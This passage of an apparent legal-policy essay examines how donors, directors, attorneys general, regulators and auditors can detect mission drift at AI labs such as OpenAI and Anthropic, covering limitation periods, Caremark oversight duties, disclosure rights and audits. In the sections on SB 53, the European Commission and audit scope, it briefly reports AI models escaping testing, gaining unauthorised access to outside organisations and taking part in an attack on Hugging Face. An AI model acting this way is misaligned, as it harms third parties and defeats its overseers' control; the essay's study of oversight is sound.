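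The longer limit makes sense because Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California, and the office has many charities to watch. But the limit also leaves investors uncertain for a decade, and witnesses will have forgotten a lot by then.

Section 12596 does not mention discovery. If courts applied the discovery rule to it, the attorney general could have more than ten years to sue. A judge would then have to decide whose knowledge counts as the office's, because the section has no rule for this. A complaint might have reached a clerk, or a lawyer working on an unrelated consumer case, long before anyone responsible for charities read it.

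A sensible rule would count only what charity regulators knew or should have found out. OpenAI's senior managers meet the attorney general's office about once a quarter. If the office were deemed to know about everything managers vaguely mentioned at these meetings, the meetings would protect OpenAI more than the public. The rule should treat a specific written disclosure as notice, but not a general statement that all is well, so that labs have a reason to be specific.

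### Directors and red flags

A director can breach a duty by ignoring a problem, even before the deadline to sue over it has passed. In Delaware, this duty is named after *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws. Shareholders who bring a Caremark claim on a company's behalf have to show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about problems or by consciously ignoring red flags.

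The most useful case for AI overseers concerns Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at the company killed people and forced it to recall all its products. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for receiving food-safety reports. Its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals, outside audits, compliance with regulations and management's reports on operations.

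In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Blue Bell's managers had decided whether to include food safety in their reports. According to JD Supra, the court said Caremark "would be a chimera" if that were enough for something "essential and mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) adds that nominal compliance with regulations did not mean the board was monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI lab are in a similar position if they hear about safety only when management raises it.

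In the January 2023 ruling *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, which concerned sexual harassment at the company, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. Officers must report red flags in their own area to their superiors or the board, and they can't dismiss credible information that the company is breaking the law as "not in my area". This matters at a lab because officers will usually see a problem before directors do. But Laster also noted that boards and senior officers may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect deception.

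The officer in that case, David Fairhurst, was the head of human resources at McDonald's and, according to the complaint, had himself harassed employees. The court later dismissed the claim against him on procedural grounds, under a rule that requires shareholders either to ask the board to sue first or to show that asking would be futile.

In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors. He accepted that they had probably known of a serious problem, since employees had filed coordinated complaints and gone on strike, a senator had made inquiries, and the board's audit committee had heard about Fairhurst's conduct. But in 2019 the directors had worked with management to hire consultants, revise policies and introduce training. Shareholders needed to show more than a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response.

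When the board promoted Steve Easterbrook to chief executive in 2015, it knew he was in a relationship with a public relations consultant who worked for the company. According to the complaint, directors accepted assurances that she would leave the McDonald's account but never checked whether she had. Laster held that the business judgment rule, which protects directors' good-faith decisions, covered the decision to hire Easterbrook. A director can therefore accept a reassurance, forget to verify it and still face no liability.

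Caremark claims rarely succeed. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 trial-court opinions issued after the Blue Bell ruling on whether to dismiss such claims. Four of the first nine claims survived, but only one of the next 12 did, and a claim that survives a motion to dismiss may still lose. Shiman's *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) examined every Delaware Caremark case and found that boards had changed their practices far more than the decisions required.

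The exception among those 12 was a case about aircraft safety at Boeing, which settled for $237 million. Shareholders sued again after a door plug failed on a Boeing jet in 2024, and the court dismissed that suit in August 2026. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* concludes that records of a good-faith oversight process are a powerful defence. Good records also help outsiders, but they do not prove that the oversight worked.

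### Does a safety mission count?

"Mission critical" in the Blue Bell case meant critical to the company's business, not to a charitable mission. Safety at an AI lab could still qualify, because a dangerous product could ruin the company as well as harm the public. JD Supra suggests that courts will expect more of boards whose products affect public health or safety. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a claim survived against the directors of a drug company whose clinical trial had to follow strict protocols and federal rules.

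However, food and drug companies operate under detailed safety laws. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* explains that Caremark liability generally covers the risk of breaking the law, not business risk. A director would be at greater risk of liability for ignoring evidence that a lab is violating its published safety framework, where a law such as California's SB 53 penalises the violation, than for letting the lab quietly drop a voluntary promise.

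OpenAI's nonprofit board may be different, because a charity's purpose is legally binding. Managers who used the charity's assets for something else could be breaking charity law, so mission drift would be closer to the kind of problem Caremark covers. But most Caremark claims come from shareholders, and a charity has none, so enforcement would probably fall to an attorney general. Anthropic's shareholders could bring the claim, but they may profit from the drift.

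### Matching the date to the overseer

Courts already ask what a reasonable person in the claimant's position would have done. They could make this test more predictable by treating overseers as knowing what they had a right to see, the expertise to understand and a duty to look for. The last column of this table is a proposal, not existing law.

| Overseer | Access and expertise | What courts should treat them as knowing |
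| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor who has left the lab | Public announcements and whatever the lab sends; expertise varies | What those documents plainly reveal |
| Sitting director | Internal documents and staff; can hire experts | What a regular review of important documents would have revealed |
| Trustee who appoints directors | Can question directors; may lack technical knowledge | What directors could properly have told them if asked |
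| Attorney general | Can investigate; few AI specialists | Specific written disclosures, and what a reasonable inquiry into serious complaints would have found |
| Regulator | Required filings and inspection powers | The contents of those filings, after a fair period for review |
| Outside evaluator | Deep technical access, often under a confidentiality agreement | Everything it found, but without attributing this to people it could not tell |

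A donor who used to run the lab should get less benefit of the doubt than a stranger, because a former insider knows which questions to ask. But donors lose their inside access when they leave the lab, so if they then ask a precise question and get a precise answer, a court should usually let them rely on it until something contradicts it.

For trustees, the starting date matters more for judging whether they neglected their duty than for their right to sue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors without winning a lawsuit, and no statute of limitations stops it from doing so. Trustees should have to ask directors regularly about the mission, but they should not be deemed to know everything the directors know, because directors owe duties to the company and may be unable to share its secrets.

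Regulators can demand more information than donors can, but a lab might send them thousands of pages, which they need time to read. A lab that buried a problem in an appendix should not be able to claim that it disclosed the problem.

An outside evaluator may know more than any other overseer but have the least power to act. It usually has no right to sue over the mission, and its contract may forbid it from warning anyone who does. If a board hires the evaluator, the board should normally be deemed to know what the evaluator found, just as courts treat claimants as knowing what their lawyers know. If management hires the evaluator and keeps the results secret, nobody outside should be deemed to know them. Otherwise a lab could show a problem to one silenced expert and later argue that its overseers had been on notice.

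### Would overseers look away?

One objection to holding overseers to a strict standard is that it may lead them to avoid information. Chief Justice Bird's dissent in the *Miller* case raised this worry about lawyers, whose written questions can become evidence that they suspected something.

Overseers gain nothing by ignoring an obvious warning, but they may try to avoid seeing one. The red-flags claim gives directors more reason to do this, since it requires proof that they actually knew of a problem. The duty to set up a reporting system discourages such avoidance, but a board can meet that duty with a fairly weak system.

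Shiman's finding that boards changed their practices is some evidence against the objection. Fear of liability seems to have led companies to do more compliance work, even though courts rarely impose liability. It is harder to say whether directors learned more as a result, since a board can order a long report to help its defense in court and then not read it.

The incentive to avoid asking questions would largely disappear if asking could never shorten an overseer's time to sue. For directors and trustees, a court could start the limitation period on the date when a competent overseer would have carried out a scheduled review. Skipping the review would then give them no extra time. Donors have no duty to hold reviews, so a routine question from a donor should not count as proof of suspicion, though a detailed accusation still should.

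### Possible rules

The table compares existing rules with some alternatives, using Musk's lawsuit of August 2024 as a test.

| Rule | Status | Would Musk have sued in time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years from when the claimant should have discovered the breach of trust | Existing law in California | No, according to the jury |
| Ten years from accrual | Existing law for California's attorney general; a proposal for donors | Yes |
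| Three years from a full answer to a specific document request | Proposal | Only if he had made a request |
| A false written assurance pauses the limit | Proposal; existing law already covers some knowing falsehoods | It depends on the starting date |

Under the document rule, a donor who saw a warning sign would have a year to ask for a specific document, such as the contract with an investor. The three-year limit would start only when the lab supplied the document and pointed to the relevant pages, so sending a large volume of paper would not be enough. A lab could still refuse, but it could then be sued for up to ten years. This would give labs a reason to answer donors who have no legal right to documents. If the donor never asked, the ordinary rule would apply.

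The assurance rule would go further than fraudulent concealment because the claimant wouldn't need to prove that the manager lied. Suppose Altman's 2020 text to Musk was false and Microsoft's deal of January 2023 exposed it. If the three-year limit had started in March 2019, about 18 months would have passed before the text paused it. The remaining 18 months would have started in January 2023 and run out around July 2024, a few weeks before Musk's federal lawsuit, though his withdrawn state lawsuit would have been in time. If the limit had started with Musk's own post in September 2020, he would have had until late 2025 or early 2026.

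Managers might respond by putting nothing in writing. An overseer could learn something from that, but honest managers would also become more guarded. The assurance rule should therefore cover only specific facts, such as "no investor has exclusive rights to our models", and should not help an overseer who already had documents showing that the statement was false. On balance, the document rule looks better because it encourages labs to supply evidence, while the assurance rule mainly punishes bad answers.

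Another proposal is to act before the transaction. An opinion column in Townhall (2026) quotes Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who warned that if the tax authorities left OpenAI's conversion unchallenged, charity law would become "a tax-advantaged staging ground for whichever venture later proves lucrative". The column calls for independent boards, mandatory disclosure when a nonprofit's mission and its economic incentives diverge, and federal enforcement before a company prepares to go public. It also reports that legal scholars Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who testified at the trial, saw no legal problem with OpenAI's structure.

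Early disclosure would make it much easier to establish when an overseer knew of a divergence, and would let the overseer object before investors committed their money. But an AI lab's mission and incentives diverge almost every day, so a duty to disclose every divergence would be unworkable.

Legislators could also set different deadlines for different remedies. A short limit would suit lawsuits that seek to undo a restructuring, because investors and employees come to depend on the new structure. A longer limit would suit requests for court orders that govern future conduct, such as restoring a nonprofit's power to block a release. Delaware's doctrine of laches already lets judges consider harm caused by delay, but a fixed rule would tell overseers in advance how long they had to seek each remedy.

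## Fixing in advance what counts as drift and what must be disclosed

If a lab and its overseers agree beforehand which changes matter, it is easier to say later when an overseer should have known of one. "Benefit humanity" is too broad to be the test, but a mission usually depends on a few observable arrangements, such as who owns the technology and how much investors may earn. An overseer can list those arrangements, write down what change in each would need explaining, and secure the right to see the document that would show it.

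Overseers have to list what counts as drift before a change happens, because afterwards managers can nearly always give a plausible reason for it, and the overseers have no earlier standard to compare it with. Musk testified that he accepted a for-profit arm as long as it served the nonprofit. He does not seem to have told OpenAI in 2019 what would show that it no longer did, and by 2026 each side could offer its own answer.

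A written list also has a drawback. The time limit for suing may start on the day an agreed warning sign appears, because overseers can then hardly argue that a reasonable person would have seen nothing to investigate. They will at least know that the time limit has started.

### Turning a mission into indicators

Directors can usually see all the documents in this table, so the last column covers everybody else.

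| What to watch | Change that needs explaining | Document that would show it | Who can get it without being a director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose clause | Any new wording | Certificate of incorporation and its amendments | Anyone who orders a copy from Delaware |
| Assets and staff | Technology or employees leave the nonprofit | Transfer agreements; the nonprofit's tax return | An attorney general, for the agreements; anyone, for the return |
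| Limits on profit | A cap rises or disappears | Investment contracts | An attorney general who investigates |
| Exclusive licences | One company gains rights that nobody else can have | The licence agreement | An attorney general; anyone, if a listed company has to file it |
| Control rights | A nonprofit or trust loses a power to appoint, remove or block | The company's certificate; voting agreements | For OpenAI, California's attorney general, 21 days ahead |
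| Resources for safety | Staff or computing power falls below a promised level | Budgets and records of computing use | For OpenAI, the Foundation's staff; few others have a clear right |
| Safety framework | A commitment weakens, or a promised review is late | The old and new versions side by side | Anyone, where the law requires publication |

None of these changes proves drift, since faithful labs also sign licences and reorganise their staff. An indicator is useful if it would appear much more often at a drifting lab than at a faithful one and management can't easily dispute whether it has appeared.

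The tax return is an underused source. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that the nonprofit had one employee that year and paid $14,076 in salaries. It reported $14.7 million in assets, which evidently excludes the market value of its stake in the business. OpenAI also answered no to a question about whether the nonprofit had disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets. Anyone can read these answers, but they are published late. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, so a change made in January 2024 could have stayed off the public record for 22 months.

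Indicators need precise wording. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit held only about 26% of the company's shares but kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the nonprofit had given up 74% of its control. An overseer who tracked "ownership" as one indicator would confuse a smaller share of future profits with a loss of control.

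The best indicator of drift in safety work is a number that management has already promised. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Outsiders had no right to see the records that would have shown how much computing power the team received. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. Safety work may have shrunk or moved to other teams, and an overseer would need staffing figures from before and after each closure to tell which.

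### From "open source" to "distribute"

OpenAI's purpose clause shows how much one changed verb can matter. Under its original certificate of incorporation from December 2015, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity registry. In April 2020, OpenAI amended the certificate so that it would instead seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit, again "when applicable". OpenAI quoted both versions in its motion for summary judgment against Musk.

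Open-sourcing software means publishing its code so that anyone can use, change and share it, whereas a company can distribute software by selling access and keeping the code secret. The amended wording therefore fitted such a business better than the old wording had. The legal obligation may have changed less than it seems, because "seek to" and "when applicable" had already given OpenAI a way out, but donors in 2016 would have had quite different expectations from donors in 2021.

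OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 five months after the amendment. An overseer who checked the certificate every quarter could have asked before that deal which technology OpenAI planned to distribute without open-sourcing it. But Delaware does not send donors a copy when a charity amends its certificate, so someone had to think to check.

One of OpenAI's two reasons for becoming less open was money, since a lab that publishes everything has less to sell to investors. Its donors had committed $1 billion in 2015, but its tax filings record only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI told the court that by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than donations could supply.

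The other reason was safety. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Musk replied, "Yup." In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI gave both reasons before it amended the certificate, which counts in its favour. But the email was private at the time, so other donors had only the public documents to go by.

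The two reasons lead to different behaviour, which an overseer can check. A lab that keeps models closed for safety should be willing to publish them once they are no longer dangerous, while a lab that does it for revenue will hold on to whatever it can sell. OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 after waiting nine months to watch for misuse, which fits the safety explanation. It had not published GPT-3 by the end of 2025, although it had released two much more capable open models that August, so by then danger is very unlikely to have been the reason GPT-3 was still closed.

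### The mission statement on the tax return

American charities also describe their mission every year on their tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording from 2016 to 2024. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In 2021 it stopped describing its aim as helping the world to build safe AI and said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022. On its return for 2024 it replaced the whole statement with one sentence saying that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

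Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, explains in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that he noticed "safely" was gone while reading the 2024 return. The word had been in only two earlier filings, although Gioino reported that it had been in all of them. The older statements had referred to "safe AI technology" instead.

OpenAI had already written the new sentence into its certificate as its purpose in April 2020. So for four years, the tax returns described the mission more fully and more reassuringly than the legal document did. An overseer who relied on the returns would have noticed the change more than five years late.

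So the loss of "safely" in 2024 is weaker evidence of recent drift than the headlines suggested. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Elsewhere on the same return, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2025 restructuring also gave safety a firmer legal basis than a line on a tax form by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

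This only partly answers Ebrahim's objection that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. A director who must consider only the mission could still argue that releasing a risky model quickly would benefit humanity more than waiting.

In 2024 OpenAI also dropped another phrase, which got less attention. It had described itself since 2016 as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The restructuring also ended the cap on investors' profits, as Not For Private Gain points out, so OpenAI removed two limits on the role of money at about the same time. It needed capital again. According to Gioino, the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt if it had not restructured.

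That is a real reason, but OpenAI had helped create it by accepting the condition. Managers who sign a contract like this can later tell their overseers, truthfully, that they have no choice. An overseer therefore needs to see the terms of a large investment before management signs, while the lab can still easily refuse them.

### Revisions to safety frameworks

A lab can keep its purpose clause unchanged while changing the promises that put it into practice. Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as Lévesque quotes it. The promises that an outsider could check were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models.

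Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous, and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest security standards without help from governments.

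Anthropic announced this change and defended it, so it was an open decision and not drift. It may still have been a retreat, because the argument about competitors was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped its example would lead rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, and that few did. Even so, the reports that partly replaced the promise only describe what the company has done and don't restrict what it can do, as the promise did.

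OpenAI's revisions are harder to classify because it kept its Preparedness Framework when it added the narrower Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The company works with outside testers under the older framework, but under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain also notes that the older framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. The older framework's stronger promises are the ones to watch because breaking them carries no legal penalty.

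A late review is a simpler indicator because nobody has to interpret wording. OpenAI said it would review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. By September 2026 the published version was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI may have reviewed the document and decided to leave it unchanged, but an overseer could have found out by asking for the date of any review and the names of the reviewers.

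The delay mattered because OpenAI had planned to write the safeguards for its most dangerous category of models before it built one. The framework still lacked them when OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached that category for hacking. In August it announced that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

### Telling adaptation from drift

In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". That description would fit almost any series of changes. Not For Private Gain used a better method in a letter about the same restructuring, listing the existing safeguards and asking whether each would survive. For some, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, the answer at the time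 was "unknown".

Comparing safeguards this way can also show that a change is less bad than it first appeared. OpenAI's original 2024 proposal might have left the mission out of the new company's legal purpose. The attorneys general insisted that it be included, and Not For Private Gain recorded in November 2025 that the company's certificate now includes it.

Management's reason should also explain the whole change. A need for capital explains why OpenAI let investors earn a return, but does not by itself explain why the cap in Microsoft's 2023 contract was due to grow by 20% a year, or why the nonprofit's employees had to move. OpenAI may have had good reasons, for example that investors would not have accepted less, but it could have supported them with the offers it turned down.

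An overseer should then ask what replaced the old limit. A lab that stops publishing its models for safety reasons but gives outside researchers supervised access still shares some of the benefit. If nothing replaced the limit, the change looks more like drift. The overseer can also ask what would make management reverse the change. A lab that closed its models because it was short of money should be able to say how much would be enough. If the managers cannot describe any circumstances in which they would go back, they have probably changed the goal as well as the method.

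These questions work best when asked before the change takes effect. In March 2019, for instance, a donor could have asked OpenAI to write down how many staff the nonprofit would employ in three years, who would own its research, and the most that investors could earn. Honest managers will sometimes miss such forecasts, because AI has developed faster than most people expected. But when they do, overseers can ask them about a specific number, which is harder to answer with general reassurance.

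### What overseers are entitled to receive

An indicator is of little use to an overseer who can't get the document it relies on. Overseers' rights to information come mainly from the promises OpenAI made to two attorneys general in October 2025, Anthropic's arrangements with its Trust, Delaware company law, and three AI statutes. One of the statutes, New York's RAISE Act, resembles California's SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

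| Source | Who receives what | When | If a statement is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | The attorney general gets notice of listed changes; the public gets a report on the mission | Notice 21 days ahead; report every year | No stated fine, but the decision not to object depended on accurate information |
| Delaware's agreement with OpenAI | The attorney general gets notice of significant governance changes | In advance | No fine among the published commitments |
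| Federal tax return | The tax authority and the public get the mission, assets and staffing | Every year | The signatory risks prosecution for perjury |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees get notice of actions that could significantly alter the company | Not public | No public penalty, but the Trust can replace directors |
| Delaware company law | Shareholders with a proper purpose get core company records; those of a public benefit corporation also get a report on the benefit | Five business days to answer a request; report at least every two years | No fixed fine; shareholders may be able to sue |
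| SB 53 | The public gets the safety framework and reports on new models; the state's emergency office gets incident reports | Framework changes within 30 days; most incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The public gets the safety framework; a new state office gets incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
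| EU AI Act | The European Commission gets the documents it requests and can obtain access to models | By the deadline it sets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The promises to the attorneys general are the most detailed. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit must notify the Attorney General's office before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a significant reduction in its own special voting rights, or a move out of California. The 21-day notice period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The company must also give the office the contract that lets the nonprofit's safety committee approve or block the company's actions.

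According to Delaware News, Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, may also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, although he is not a member. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. If management tells the directors too little, however, these rights don't give him the missing information.

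The notice requirement has gaps where OpenAI changed most in the past. The memorandum does not list exclusive licences, transfers of staff or new terms for investors. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to sell material assets, but the nonprofit does not have to warn the attorney general before approving a sale. The list also omits changes to the nonprofit's own purpose clause, which OpenAI amended in 2020. OpenAI could not easily use that gap, since it also promised that the company's mission would be identical to the nonprofit's. Adding licences and investment terms to the list would therefore be more valuable than adding the purpose clause.

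Somebody also has to enforce filing duties. Under the instructions on California's registration form, charities must register within 30 days of receiving assets. OpenAI reported first receiving assets on 7 January 2016, but the attorney general's office stamped its form on 28 August 2017, so the registration was apparently more than a year and a half late.

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which covers the right to inspect a corporation's books, helps shareholders more than donors. In a nonprofit without shareholders, that right belongs to the members. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, only directors were members, and they stopped being members when they left the board. The same filing lists Musk as a director. Unless OpenAI had changed its bylaws, he had a right to inspect its books until he left the board in February 2018, before most of the events he later sued over.

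Shareholders who want to investigate wrongdoing have to show some credible basis for suspecting it. An indicator the company agreed to in advance could help supply that basis. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited shareholders to formal records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received, so they would rarely get private notes like Brockman's.

Anthropic has published much less about what its Trust receives. It said when it introduced the Trust in 2023 that the special shares entitle trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Only the unpublished trust agreement would show which actions count and how much notice trustees get. The Trust is also a shareholder, so it can probably inspect records under section 220 unless it has agreed not to. The directors it elects can see far more, because Delaware law gives directors access to any records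 reasonably related to their role.

SB 53 comes closest to a law against false reassurance. It bars large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely misjudges the company's safety may escape a penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

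The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model must be reported if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, it is reportable only if the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported. After that attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI itself asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits.

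### The European Commission's questions

The events of summer 2026 show how a regulator can build on a company's own disclosure. Without waiting for a regulator to ask, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By mid-October the office had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic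 replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

A company's answer to a formal request is better evidence than a voluntary blog post. The company risks a fine if it gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even when the original incident broke no rule. The Commission also chooses the topics, so it can notice if a reply leaves one out.

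On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it could open formal proceedings in December or January. In the United States, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both companies about their safety incidents.

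The Commission may lack the authority to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the case as a test of that question. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

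The Commission has the better argument on policy, because these models harmed outsiders before their release, but the text of the exemption may still favour the companies. If the companies win, the Commission could have trouble getting information about models during development, when a lab makes many of its safety decisions.

### What disclosure rights cannot do

A company whose duties are vague can meet them with vague disclosures. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. OpenAI must also report every year on progress towards its mission, but it could meet that requirement by listing good works. The group therefore published eight topics that the first report, due around the end of October 2026, should cover. It asked OpenAI to list each time the safety committee delayed a release, and to give figures on the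 committee's funding and staff that readers could compare from year to year.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, because readers learn that something is missing and an investigator can later ask for it. An overseer negotiating a private agreement could copy this rule.

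Overseers can also receive too much information. In the Hugging Face episode, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which no part-time director could have read. A director would learn more from a one-page quarterly report showing which indicators had changed, and should have the right to see the records behind any entry.

Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting who sees a document than for hiding that it exists. A lab could tell the public that it has signed an exclusive licence and when the licence ends, but give the price and technical terms only to the attorney general. When managers object that even the existence of a deal is sensitive, they can ask to delay disclosure for a fixed period, so that the overseer knows when to ask again.

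Some companies have gone to court to avoid disclosure. Musk's xAI, for example, is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, arguing that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

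A win for xAI could encourage challenges to the public reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably be safer from challenge, since they don't reveal secrets to competitors. Rights that a lab grants by contract are safer still, because a company would struggle to argue that the government forced it to disclose what it had agreed to disclose. Donors and investors have the most power to obtain such rights before they hand over their money. Musk had already donated to OpenAI when he had to ask Altman what it had agreed with Microsoft.

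## Commissioning audits and outside tests

An overseer with a right to see a document still has to trust that the lab wrote it accurately and left nothing out. In an audit, someone independent checks a claim against evidence that management did not select. Who selects the evidence matters most, because a clean review of documents that management chose can be worth no more than a reassurance.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of auditors to check what leading AI developers claim about safety and security. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the details are rightly confidential and only experts can interpret them.

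### What to audit

Safety and security are only part of a lab's mission, so an overseer has to decide what to audit. The main options are the lab's finances, its compliance with its safety framework, its governance and the behaviour of its models.

An ordinary financial audit checks whether the accounts are accurate, so it can miss drift that is accurately recorded. When OpenAI moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into its for-profit, the accounts could have recorded the transfer correctly without anyone asking whether it served the mission. An overseer should therefore ask for an audit that lists everything that left the nonprofit and what the nonprofit received in return, and that includes an independent valuation. Such an audit is probably the best way to detect drift towards profit.

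An audit that checks whether a lab follows its current safety framework can show that the lab is breaking its commitments, but not that it has weakened them. One of Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but an auditor who read only the current text would miss it. The overseer should ask the auditor to check the lab against an older version too, and to list the differences between the two versions.

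A governance audit checks whether the board received the information it was owed, by comparing what staff knew, and when, with the papers that reached directors. Not For Private Gain could not settle whether OpenAI's safety committee knew of the earlier failures before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor with the committee's papers and the staff's incident reports could probably do so in a few days. This kind of audit tests management's reassurances most directly, but a fully informed board can still approve a change that betrays the mission.

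Tests of model behaviour are the most developed kind of outside check but the least informative about mission drift. They are worth doing, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a lab may make its models behave well only out of commercial caution, and one that is still faithful to its mission may build a dangerous model by mistake. Test results become evidence of drift mainly when an overseer compares them over several years and finds that the lab now releases models it would once have held back.

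### Setting the scope

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test a lab's best-known product and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards. Financial audits can have the same problem. OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024, so a clean audit of the nonprofit alone would have covered almost none of what OpenAI did.

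A review can cover many test runs and still be narrow in scope. After disclosing Claude's three break-ins during testing, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other incidents. An overseer should settle such questions of scope in the contract before the audit begins. The audit report should also list what the auditor left out and why, and the auditor should be free to widen the scope if something looks wrong.

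### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

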